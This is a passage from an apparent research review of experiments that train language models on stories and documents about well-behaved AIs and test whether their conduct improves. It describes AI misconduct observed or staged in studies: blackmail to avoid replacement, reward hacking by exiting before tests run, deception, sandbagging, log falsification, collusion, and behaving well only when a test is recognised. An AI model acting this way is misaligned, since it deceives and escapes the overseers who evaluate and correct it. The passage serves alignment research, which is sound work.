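Researchers could adapt these tests to a principle such as "an AI should accept shutdown". They could give the model a task where the principle matters but isn't mentioned, or have another model argue for resisting shutdown over several turns. The probes would be harder to adapt, because a principle is not true or false in the way a claim about baking temperature is. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated facts, and they list values and larger systems of belief as open questions.

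### Prompts that restore cues from training

Even a varied set of far tests can miss a behaviour that appears only in response to a cue from training. Dubiński and colleagues studied this in models trained on harmful data, using three mitigations against emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, or changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable. All three reduced misalignment on standard questions, often to almost nothing. The researchers then repeated the questions with some feature of the training prompts included.

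| Mitigation | Model and training data | Cue restored | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in good examples | GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chats | Request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing in good examples | GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Good examples afterwards | GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Same | Near zero | 0.41% |
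| Prompts that give a good reason | GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Classroom wording around the question | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | GPT-4.1, answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

Answers to the standard questions were a poor measure of how much bad data a model had been trained on. When 90% of the training mixture was insecure code, at most 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to these questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 43.3% when it was asked to answer as a Python string. With this cue, the bad behaviour extended beyond coding to harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to programming.

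Harmless wording could cue misaligned answers. The classroom prompt did so even though it stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same prompt, so the wording alone did not cause them. Models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code also gave misaligned answers when a system prompt told them to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". But the effect depended on the model, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the classroom prompt.

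Two changes to the training data made the training prompt less likely to trigger misaligned answers later. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When given that prompt again after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a related experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% when a model had written the training answers without reasoning first, and 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning.

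These results suggest two further checks for counter-stereotypical examples. The first is to remove the cues that accompanied good behaviour in training. If every training story features a named AI in a physical workplace, such as a harbour or a hospital, the far test should include prompts with no name and no workplace. The second is to restore cues associated with the old stereotype, for example by rewriting an office email scenario as a thriller. The stories may have improved the model's usual behaviour while leaving it able to act as the treacherous character in thrillers, much as GPT-4o could still adopt a malicious persona after training on helpful chats when it answered as a Python string.

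This is an inference from experiments with bad training data, but Dubiński and colleagues suggest an explanation that would apply to good data too, which is that a model fits its training examples partly by changing its overall tendencies and partly by learning tendencies tied to particular contexts. They also cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts eliminated misbehaviour in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent. The benefit of good examples in that experiment depended heavily on the format. We can't tell from either study how large the effect would be for stories about admirable AIs, which differ from both insecure code and ordinary safety training.

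Developers know what cues their own examples contain, so they can remove those cues systematically. The cues for the old stereotype are much harder to list, because they come from all of the pretraining text. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that an exhaustive search for triggers is practical, even for the smaller datasets in their experiments.

### Testing again after further training

Developers usually continue training a model after it has learned from stories or documents. This later training can cause wash-out, the loss of a trained behaviour, so a change that looks general in an earlier test may be missing from the finished model. It can also have effects that earlier tests did not predict.

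*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found such an effect in an experiment on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model might make a program exit before any tests run. Models that learn to reward hack during RL can become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could prevent this misalignment by presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws in their tests.

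They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 such documents, then gave it belief tests adapted mainly from Slocum and colleagues. Compared with the original model, the trained model more often endorsed the new view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks, and defended it in debate. It also judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably.

The researchers then used RL on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. The document-trained models became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. On a combined score from ten measures, the four document-trained runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and the five others from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the probability that those four runs would score highest is 1 in 126, or about 0.008, the lowest value possible with so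 few runs. The documents failed to prevent the misalignment from spreading, but an instruction in the RL prompts with the same idea, that reward hacking was acceptable, did prevent it.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the results of an act determine whether it is right. The original model had no such association. After training on the documents and the same RL, the model gave consequentialist reasons for its moral choices much more often. Stories about AIs that welcome shutdown are meant to weaken an association the model already has, which by this account is harder than creating a new one.

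The evidence for this account comes from only one model and one set of programming problems. The documents had also increased misbehaviour before any RL, mainly in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to stop the launch of a monitoring system. The difference between the two groups of reward hackers remained significant without that scenario (p = 0.016). Even so, the experiment shows why Jose and Stastny think the belief tests may mislead, since a model that passed them still responded badly to later training. A developer should therefore repeat the near and far tests after further training, on the story-trained model and each of its controls.

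### Separating prior behaviour, in-domain learning and spread

A model's test score after training can reflect behaviour it already had, behaviour it learned directly from the examples, and behaviour that generalised from them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to separate these in models trained on harmful data. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

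The benchmark tests each model on the same items before and after fine-tuning to account for prior behaviour. To exclude in-domain learning, the researchers assigned each item to one of 15 subject areas and removed items that matched the training data. For example, they left out requests for malware when testing a model trained on insecure code. If the training data directly targeted one of the eight behaviours, they reported that behaviour separately to check that the training had worked. For twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets, they also trained a control with the same prompts and settings but good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so neither the prompts nor the fine-tuning process explains the results.

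Models start with different rates of each behaviour, so Domingues and colleagues express an increase as a share of the largest increase possible. If r is the rate before training and r′ the rate after it, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 75% gives a shift of 0.5, the same as a rise from zero to 50%. For training meant to reduce misbehaviour, the equivalent measure is (r − r′) / r, the share of the original misbehaviour that training removed. In the invented example about shutdown stories, this share is 75% on the near test and 15% on the far test. The measure also makes it fairer to compare near and far tests that start from different rates.

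Domingues and colleagues applied the benchmark to eight open models, each fine-tuned on all thirteen datasets. They compared the results with those from the eight open-ended questions that many studies of emergent misalignment use. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18 on the benchmark's scale. Training on incorrect maths answers also produced none, but deception rose by 0.31. After training on good examples, a single score could similarly hide that a model had become more accepting of shutdown but no more honest.

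The benchmark also measures general competence, because a less capable model can give worse answers without any change in its disposition. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, so some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, with a shift of 0.001. The fine-tuning method changed only some parts of the network, and the model's design may have limited its effect. When a model shows no change on prompts unlike its training examples, researchers need to confirm that training changed its behaviour on prompts that resemble them.

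Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test items but not the variation between training runs.

### Models that recognise tests and judges that reward tone

A model may behave well in a honeypot evaluation because it recognises the test. Training on stories about AIs facing temptation could make this more likely, since the stories resemble the scenarios researchers stage. An opposite-content control wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Stories about treacherous AIs contain the same kinds of scenario, so both models might learn to recognise tests and both might improve, as they did on the far test in the invented example. OpenAI says its study of alignment documents did not control for test recognition.

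Other experiments suggest that a model's beliefs about what its evaluators want can affect test results. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for sycophancy made a model more aware of being evaluated. Separately, OpenAI used contrasting sets of documents to change a model's beliefs about whether its grader rewarded secretly breaking rules to complete a task or honestly admitting failure. The model's honesty in alignment tests depended on these beliefs.

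One check is to run the same scenario twice, once with a system prompt that indicates an evaluation and once with a prompt that indicates ordinary use. If a story-trained model behaves well only in the first version, it has learned to behave well when it expects assessment. Looking for mentions of tests in the model's written reasoning can also help, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

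Researchers often use another language model to judge answers. A model trained on gentle, thoughtful stories is likely to write in that style, and the judge might give its answers higher scores for their tone even if the decisions are no better. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that judges can misread intent and react to phrasing. They used two judges from different companies and asked each about specific behaviours instead of alignment in general, but only one person checked the judges' scores against human judgement.

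A good score can also come from an undesirable change. Kumar and colleagues used a judge to rate sycophancy in replies to requests for advice, including how far each reply validated the user. The models trained on documents about exploitative users received the lowest sycophancy scores, normally the best result. But these models were also much more suspicious of users. When asked to describe the user before replying, they mentioned manipulation, deception or similar motives in 36% of their descriptions, compared with at most 8% for the other models.

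Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring actions directly where they can. Measuring the money sent in a trust game requires no judge, and a program can check whether a model ran a forbidden command. When the action is a piece of writing, such as a blackmail email, a judge can assess it apart from the model's other text. Jose and Stastny used one judge to read the full transcript of their blackmail scenario and another to read only the emails the model sent. Before relying on a judge, researchers could also test whether it is scoring tone, by checking whether it rates a warm, considerate email that contains a threat above a curt one that doesn't.

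## Articles and scenarios that depict well-behaved AIs

Two public experiments have trained models on the same collection of machine-written articles and scenarios about AIs. Tice and colleagues created the collection and pretrained small models on it. The models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose harmful actions much less often in multiple-choice questions. OpenAI later trained a larger model on part of the collection. That model improved less on the same questions, and the documents' message did little to improve its behaviour in conversations or in tasks with tools.

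### Documents written from the test questions

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, to familiarise the models with the format of the tests. The models differed in what they read about AI:

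- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text, including whatever it contained about AI.
- The filtered model read the same text without most of its discussion of AI.
- The misaligned-document model read the unfiltered text plus about 5.5 billion tokens about AIs that choose harmful or self-serving actions. These made up about 1% of its training data.
- The aligned-document model read the unfiltered text plus the same amount about AIs that face similar choices and act as their developers would want.

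To write the documents, the researchers began with the test. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 more than 100 texts about AI risk, including blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, and had it use them to write short scenarios in which an AI chooses between two actions. They told Claude to make the harmful action tempting rather than cartoonishly evil. In one scenario, an AI designing its own successor can make the successor adopt the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals but seemingly obedient to evaluators.

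Several other language models then turned each of these 2,671 scenarios into documents. They received the scenario, the action the AI took and the action it rejected. They then had to write a text in a particular form, such as a research paper, a news article, a lecture transcript or a film summary, explaining why the AI preferred the first action and would not take the second. They could paraphrase the two options but not copy them. This produced about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario, or nearly 15 million in total.

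One of the aligned documents summarises a film about Lumen, an AI that designs its own successors and decides to give them human values instead of making them as powerful as possible. One of the misaligned documents, written as a research paper, describes an AI that checks another AI's code, finds a security hole and reports the code as safe, because an honest report would lead to an audit.

To test the models, the researchers presented each scenario as a question with two options. They averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the options, so the averages don't depend on a model's tendency to pick the first option, which can be strong in small models.

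### Before and after post-training

The aligned documents reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the questions that had matching documents, and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had none. The table gives the results for all the main versions of the experiment, including some that added the documents only late in training. The post-training figures come from tests without a system prompt.

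| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered text | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
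| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that this was because the filtered model's training data contained very little about AIs in high-stakes situations. The aligned documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Combining the two methods brought the base model's rate on article questions down to 4%, but after post-training the filtering made little further difference. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without removing anything from the web text.

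In post-training, the models were first trained to imitate 2.15 million conversations, then trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to prefer the better one. Afterwards, the gap between the unfiltered and aligned-document models on article questions had narrowed from 36 points to 22. When the system prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the aligned-document model.

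The aligned-document model became slightly worse during post-training, with its rate of misaligned choices rising from 9% to 13% without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly taught the model to handle toxic or dangerous requests from users, whereas the documents and the test concern an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. Because of this mismatch, we can't tell from the experiment how the documents would compare with post-training aimed at these behaviours. OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action on 15% of the article questions. It differs from the experimental models in many other ways, but its score shows that a model can do nearly as well on this test without the documents.

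The documents also worked when the researchers added them late. In one version, they trained the finished unfiltered base model on another billion tokens, half of them aligned documents and half repeated midtraining text. After post-training, this model scored almost as well as the one trained on ten times as many documents from start to finish. Models given the same late amount during midtraining instead did worse after post-training, with a rate of 24%. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for these differences, and with one training run of each version, chance could account for some of them.

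Including the misaligned documents throughout training slightly increased the base model's misaligned choices on article questions. After post-training, however, the same model made 27% misaligned choices, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

On the textbook questions after post-training, the aligned documents reduced misaligned choices by about 20 points, but the misaligned documents also reduced them by about 10. Half or more of the improvement could therefore come from training on documents about the topic, whatever their message. The message clearly mattered in the late versions, though, because late misaligned documents left the models worse than the unfiltered one even after post-training.

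### How closely the tests resemble the documents

The effect was at least as large on the textbook questions, for which the aligned-document model had no matching texts to recall. The base model's misaligned choices fell by 85% on these questions and by 79% on the article questions. The model must have learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios.

The textbook questions are still close to the training documents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, with the same two-option structure and many of the same themes. In one training document, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after its permissions change, and reports the gap instead of exploiting it. In one textbook question, an AI finds a way through several layers of safety defences and must choose between exploiting it and reporting it. A model could answer such questions correctly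 by learning only that the AI tells its operators in short scenarios about AI safety, without acquiring a general disposition to be honest.

The questions also make it easy to tell which answer the developers want. Tice and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. As a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time. When they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that option 99% of the time. They take this as evidence that the questions measure obvious forms of misalignment. This result also means that a capable model can get a good score simply by recognising the approved answer. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were less able to do this, but the aligned documents may have helped them by describing thousands of approved answers.

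Two further experiments tested whether more general depictions of good AIs would have the same effect. The first used about 880 million tokens of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI companion. The second used 28,872 stories about a virtuous character named by a special token that the model had not seen before. The stories were set in many places and periods, and most did not involve the high-stakes situations in the test. During the test, the researchers told the model that it was this character. They added each set during midtraining to models previously trained only on filtered text.

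Both sets of stories were much less effective than the scenario documents. The stories about the special character led to fewer misaligned choices than ordinary unfiltered text, but so did filtering alone. Tice and colleagues say the main reason may be that the scenario documents resemble the test. They also note that most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters, and that a small model may be unable to apply lessons from everyday scenes to high-stakes decisions. By contrast, the stories used by Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail in a much more capable model.

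The researchers also gave the models a personality questionnaire, which resembles the documents less than the textbook questions do. The models had to say how the AI would respond in everyday situations, such as when a user wants revenge on a business rival. The aligned-document base model showed less Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one, but the models barely differed on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect on general personality. Post-training removed most of the differences.

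### Later training on harmless and harmful data

To test whether further training would wash out the effect, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on about 1.9 million more conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python programming tasks. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed close to their post-training levels throughout. An early draft of the paper reported that some models drifted back towards their behaviour before post-training, but a longer run with a different data mixture did not reproduce the drift.

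The result was very different when the researchers fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four developed emergent misalignment after each kind of training, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the aligned-document model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

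The persona account from earlier can explain how this might happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents had made a good assistant 99 times as probable as a malicious one. If each piece of harmful advice is three times as likely to come from the malicious assistant, five examples are enough to make the malicious assistant more probable, because 3⁵ is 243, which is greater than 99. Thousands of such examples would outweigh even a strong initial preference for a good character, unless the model had another explanation for them.

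O'Brien, who co-wrote the paper, describes later work that tries to explain away the misaligned behaviour during training, using a method similar to inoculation. He reports modestly positive results so far.

### The same documents in a larger model

The experiments on small models did not show whether the effect would survive in a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI tested this by making three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. Its researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned documents. The third skipped this stage and served as the baseline.

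All three models then went through the same reasoning training, which consisted of imitation followed by RL on tasks that included mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or strengthen the effect of the documents. Afterwards, the models performed about equally well on science and programming tests, so any differences in conduct are unlikely to come from differences in ability.

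On the multiple-choice questions written by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents did best, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on misaligned documents, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also scored much higher than the small models, which left less room for the documents to raise their scores.

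The researchers next used seven chat tests that differ more from the documents. Some concern ordinary use. One measures whether the model follows clauses of OpenAI's written rules for its models, and another continues real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. A third presents difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, including health and engineering, and scores replies for qualities such as concern for long-term consequences and respect for people's choices. Other tests are closer to the documents' themes, such as a version of the blackmail test and a scenario in which the model could remove safety checks to make a system more efficient.

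On five of the seven tests, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. The aligned documents led to better scores on the blackmail scenario, and the misaligned documents led to better scores on the test with twelve fields. One difference in each direction is about what we might expect if the message had no consistent effect. The blackmail result would need to hold up in repeated training runs before it could count as evidence that the message generalised to that scenario.

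More surprisingly, both trained models scored at least as well as the baseline on all seven tests, and substantially better on the blackmail scenario and the test with twelve fields. Even training on documents about AIs that deceive their makers apparently improved the model's conduct.

**Agentic tests.** In the last group of tests, the model had to carry out tasks itself. Some tests gave it opportunities to break rules secretly or to underperform on purpose. Others used programming problems that could not be solved honestly, for example because they required an impossibly short program, so the model's code could pass only by cheating.

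On average, the three models did not differ significantly in these tasks. The model trained on aligned documents did best in the tests of log falsification and collusion between AI agents, but worst in a test that involved checking a long document. Deception and secret cooperation between AIs are common themes in the training documents, so the model might have done well in those two tests because they resemble its training data. The two good results might also be due to chance, since there were many tests and only one model of each kind.

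The effect of the documents therefore depends on how closely a test resembles them. Their message affects answers to the multiple-choice questions, but both kinds of documents seem to help on the chat tests, and neither helps on average on the agentic tests. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model had mostly learned how AIs behave in scenarios of a certain type. Further RL changed the chat and agentic scores more than the documents did.

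### Exposure to the topic or to its message

The aligned and misaligned documents moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions on the multiple-choice questions but not in the chat tests. The chat result is evidence that training on documents does more than make a good or bad character more probable. OpenAI suggests that the effect in chat comes from exposure to the topic. Both sets of documents discuss deception, oversight and loss of control at length, and may make these ideas more prominent in the model however the AI in the documents behaves. The model might then be more likely to detect when a request raises such an issue.

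The researchers add that this prominence might help a model learn good behaviour from fewer examples during RL. The models' alignment scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail. But this experiment rewarded correct answers to problems, not honesty or caution, and it isn't clear how a model that thinks more readily about deception would learn from those rewards to avoid it.

Another possible reason the misaligned documents did no harm is that they present bad behaviour as a problem. The paper about the deceptive code checker treats the deception as a safety failure and proposes ways to prevent it. A news article in the same collection describes an AI that joins other AIs in deceiving humans, then discusses the safeguards needed in such cases. A model trained on these texts learns that some AIs deceive people, but also that the writer disapproves. If the assistant character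 takes its values from the writers rather than from the AIs they describe, it would learn much the same values from the misaligned documents as from the aligned ones. The misaligned documents are therefore an imperfect opposite-content control.

OpenAI also gave its baseline model no unrelated text in place of the documents, so the advantage of the two trained models could come from the extra training alone. Researchers could separate the effect of the topic from that of the moral judgement by using neutral descriptions of AI oversight in which no AI has to choose between good and bad behaviour. Without these controls or repeated training runs, exposure to the topic is a plausible but unproven cause.

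Results from the small models partly support this hypothesis, since misaligned documents throughout training also left them better behaved after post-training. However, OpenAI added its documents after pretraining, and misaligned documents added at that point made the small models behave worse. The tests may explain this difference, because the small models were tested only on questions similar to the documents, and misaligned documents lowered the scores of OpenAI's model on such questions too. The small models weren't tested in chat, so we can't tell whether the harmful message would also have stopped mattering for them on prompts less like the documents.

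### What other documents or training might change

OpenAI describes its results as preliminary and names several limits, most importantly that it tried only one collection of documents. These texts describe invented AIs in invented scenarios and explain the AI's choice from the outside. Documents about the specific principles of the model being trained might work differently. For example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents substantially reduced misconduct in agentic tests. OpenAI's negative result for scenario documents therefore shouldn't count against every kind of document training. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

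OpenAI added the documents at only one point in training and suggests that earlier exposure might last better through RL. In the small models, the aligned documents had nearly the same effect after post-training whether the model read them throughout or only at the end, which gives little reason to expect a large difference. But those models did not go through RL, where OpenAI saw the documents' influence fade.

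Leaving out safety training made the experiment easier to interpret but less like the development of a released model. Safety training could build on a small effect of the documents, or improve all three models so much that the documents no longer made a difference. The small models received safety training, and differences between them remained afterwards. However, their safety examples covered other behaviours and their tests closely resembled the documents, so we can't infer from them what would happen in OpenAI's chat and agentic tests.

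Both trained models could also have scored well in chat because they recognised the tests, since both kinds of documents describe researchers watching what an AI does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's researchers also warn that making the topic more prominent could make misconduct harder to monitor. Models could then score better on tests while their bad behaviour in ordinary use became harder to detect.

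Baines and colleagues cite the original experiment as evidence that documents can steer later behaviour, but note that most reproducible work of this kind uses fairly small models and datasets. Geodesic Research, which ran the original experiment, now says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through the post-training used for commercial systems. It thinks RL on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and is concentrating on how to give models good tendencies that last through it.

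## Stories that narrate an AI's reasons, and documents that state its principles

The documents OpenAI tested describe invented AIs from the outside. Anthropic has trained models on documents about Claude's principles, and on stories that narrate what an AI character thinks while it decides. In Anthropic's experiments, these texts greatly reduced blackmail in honeypot evaluations. Other groups have had more mixed results with similar texts.

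### Fiction about AIs that follow the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded this by accident, or training in other skills might have generalised badly. The third explanation was that the safety training lacked tool use, so the models might have fallen back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs. Stories offered a way to test this. If expectations from pretraining cause the misbehaviour, using stories to change them should reduce it even when the later training stays the same.

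The researchers used a base model to write the 14 million tokens of stories. Its prompt contained the constitution, followed by a statement that Anthropic had asked Claude for fiction about superintelligent AI and an introduction to one such story, whose AI character embodied the constitution's principles. The model then wrote the story.

The researchers trained a base model on the stories and then on a generic set of chat transcripts, which turned it into an assistant. A baseline model was trained only on the chat transcripts. The story-trained model misbehaved significantly less often in the honeypot evaluations. Both models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that publication could not have been in their pretraining data.

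This supports the idea that the misbehaviour came from pretraining, but it doesn't identify science fiction as the source. A model could also learn blackmail from novels about human employees who fear dismissal, or from the convention that a secret revealed early in a plot matters later. Stories about honourable AIs might reduce blackmail whichever of these was the source.

The comparison also lacks a control model trained on stories in which AIs behave badly. Documents about deceptive AIs improved OpenAI's blackmail results too, so some of Anthropic's improvement may have come from the topic of the stories rather than the characters' good conduct.

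### Documents about Claude

Most of Anthropic's training text discusses the constitution directly. To write it, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, like blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then drafted several documents for each subtype. A new instance of Claude rewrote every draft to fit the constitution better, and a scoring step removed those that still departed from it. The researchers wanted the variety of real web text, so they let some documents criticise the constitution, but they did not allow any to quote Claude breaking it.

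Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of document. The most effective either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Training on a varied mixture of more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling as the mixture approached 350 million tokens.

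A model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check this, the researchers compared models trained on different mixtures and found that those with better recall of the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions. Models that gave better answers also tended to blackmail less. But larger training collections could improve both recall and conduct without recall affecting conduct. Later, RL improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions.

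The researchers also tested whether the document format matters. For each set of documents, they had Claude write user questions that the documents could answer, and used lightly rephrased versions of the documents as the assistant's replies. They trained separate models on the documents and on these chats. The document-trained models recalled the constitution more accurately and invented fewer details about it than the chat-trained models did. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

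Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents because pretraining consists of them, while chats mostly teach it how to use information it has already learned. A chat about an unfamiliar constitution could therefore teach the model that the assistant makes things up about this subject. The comparison covered only knowledge and stated views, so it doesn't establish that documents prevent blackmail better than chats do.

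A model trained on documents about Claude must also learn that it is Claude. The gap mentioned earlier between answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" remained even when the later chat examples included high-quality answers in line with the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has not fully attached to the Claude character. If so, some of the benefit might disappear in a scenario that gives the AI another name. Repeating the honeypots under random names, as the researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4, would test this.

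### Stories with an inner monologue

Kutasov and colleagues then wrote roughly 12,000 more stories, totalling about 30 million tokens, in which the narrator describes the AI character's reasoning and inner state. Many are about difficult but ordinary conversations with users, in which the character sets boundaries, deals with self-criticism or stays calm, and the narration presents this as psychologically healthy. The researchers reasoned that a model's representation of a character draws heavily on human psychology, so an assistant with these habits might behave in unfamiliar situations as a stable person would.

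Adding the stories to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour in the honeypots by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large collection of constitution documents that emphasised positive fiction reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The persona account gives one reason why narrated thoughts could help. In the earlier invented example, one story about an AI accepting shutdown raised the probability of a cooperative character only from 50% to 75%, because a treacherous character might also accept while biding its time. The story could raise the probability further if it also narrated a sincere belief that the decision is right. If a cooperative character would accept shutdown with that belief 60% of the time and a treacherous one 1% of the time, the probability would rise from 50% to 98%.

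Anthropic's experiment does not isolate the effect of the inner monologue, because it did not include the same stories without it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of the stories matter. They believe the psychological themes contribute, but accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well.

### Persistence through reinforcement learning

To see whether the effect would last through RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model from Anthropic's smaller Haiku class:

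- The baseline model learned from general chat and tool-use examples, mostly about tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- Another version read the constitution documents before the same general examples.
- Another read the documents, then learned from high-quality demonstrations of harmless conduct.
- Another read the documents, then learned from high-quality answers to questions about its values and beliefs.

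All four then went through RL on tasks that target harmlessness. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably. These versions also did better on a light version of Anthropic's automated conduct assessment, which covers much more than blackmail.

Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other versions were also trained on different demonstrations. RL that rewards only correct code or completed tasks would be a harder test of whether that effect persists, because the RL used here aimed at the same kind of conduct that the documents describe. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Jose and Stastny's experiment supports that caution,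 since documents failed to contain the effects of reward hacking.

Anthropic's released models provide little evidence about the effect of the documents alone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of trials, and Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and from Opus 4.5 on it combined the documents with better demonstrations, more varied RL and other improvements.

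### Stories about benevolent beings

The Hyperstition project writes large amounts of fiction for training language models. Its first collection, described in *Silicon Morality Plays*, reworked the plots of existing stories, adding three random tropes to each for variety. For its next collection, the project adopted an idea associated with Alexander Turner, in which a developer tells the model that it is an unfamiliar kind of being with no bad reputation, instead of trying to outweigh thousands of stories about bad AIs. This idea resembles the special-token stories that Tice and colleagues tested.

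*Special Persona Training* describes about 40,000 stories, each roughly 10,000 words long, about angel-like beings who steadfastly help humanity. The stories take place in settings such as ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China and the Great Depression, and their forms include folk tales, journals and novels written as letters. The being may be the hero, an adviser or just a member of the household. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution. The being's name is a placeholder that researchers can replace with any symbol.

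Geodesic Research trained models on the stories and told them in a system prompt that they were such beings. *Special Persona Training* calls the results mildly positive, but tentatively finds the stories less effective than dense, repetitive text stating that the beings are always good and that the model is one of them. It gives no figures, so we can't judge the size of the difference or rule out chance.

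The difference may be due to how much of the text is relevant, as it may be for Tice and colleagues' rewritten novels. Most of a long story is about other things, while a page that repeats one claim about the beings contains little else to learn. Anthropic's stories with narrated reasoning may avoid some of this problem because more of their text is about how the AI decides.

But blunt text might teach a narrower lesson. The test's system prompt told the model that it was one of the beings, almost exactly as the blunt text did, so the test was closer to the blunt text than to the stories. A better comparison would also measure conduct without that prompt, or in tasks with tools. *Special Persona Training* also warns that models in public use could become confused if developers misled them into believing they were angels.

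### The same examples with different reasons

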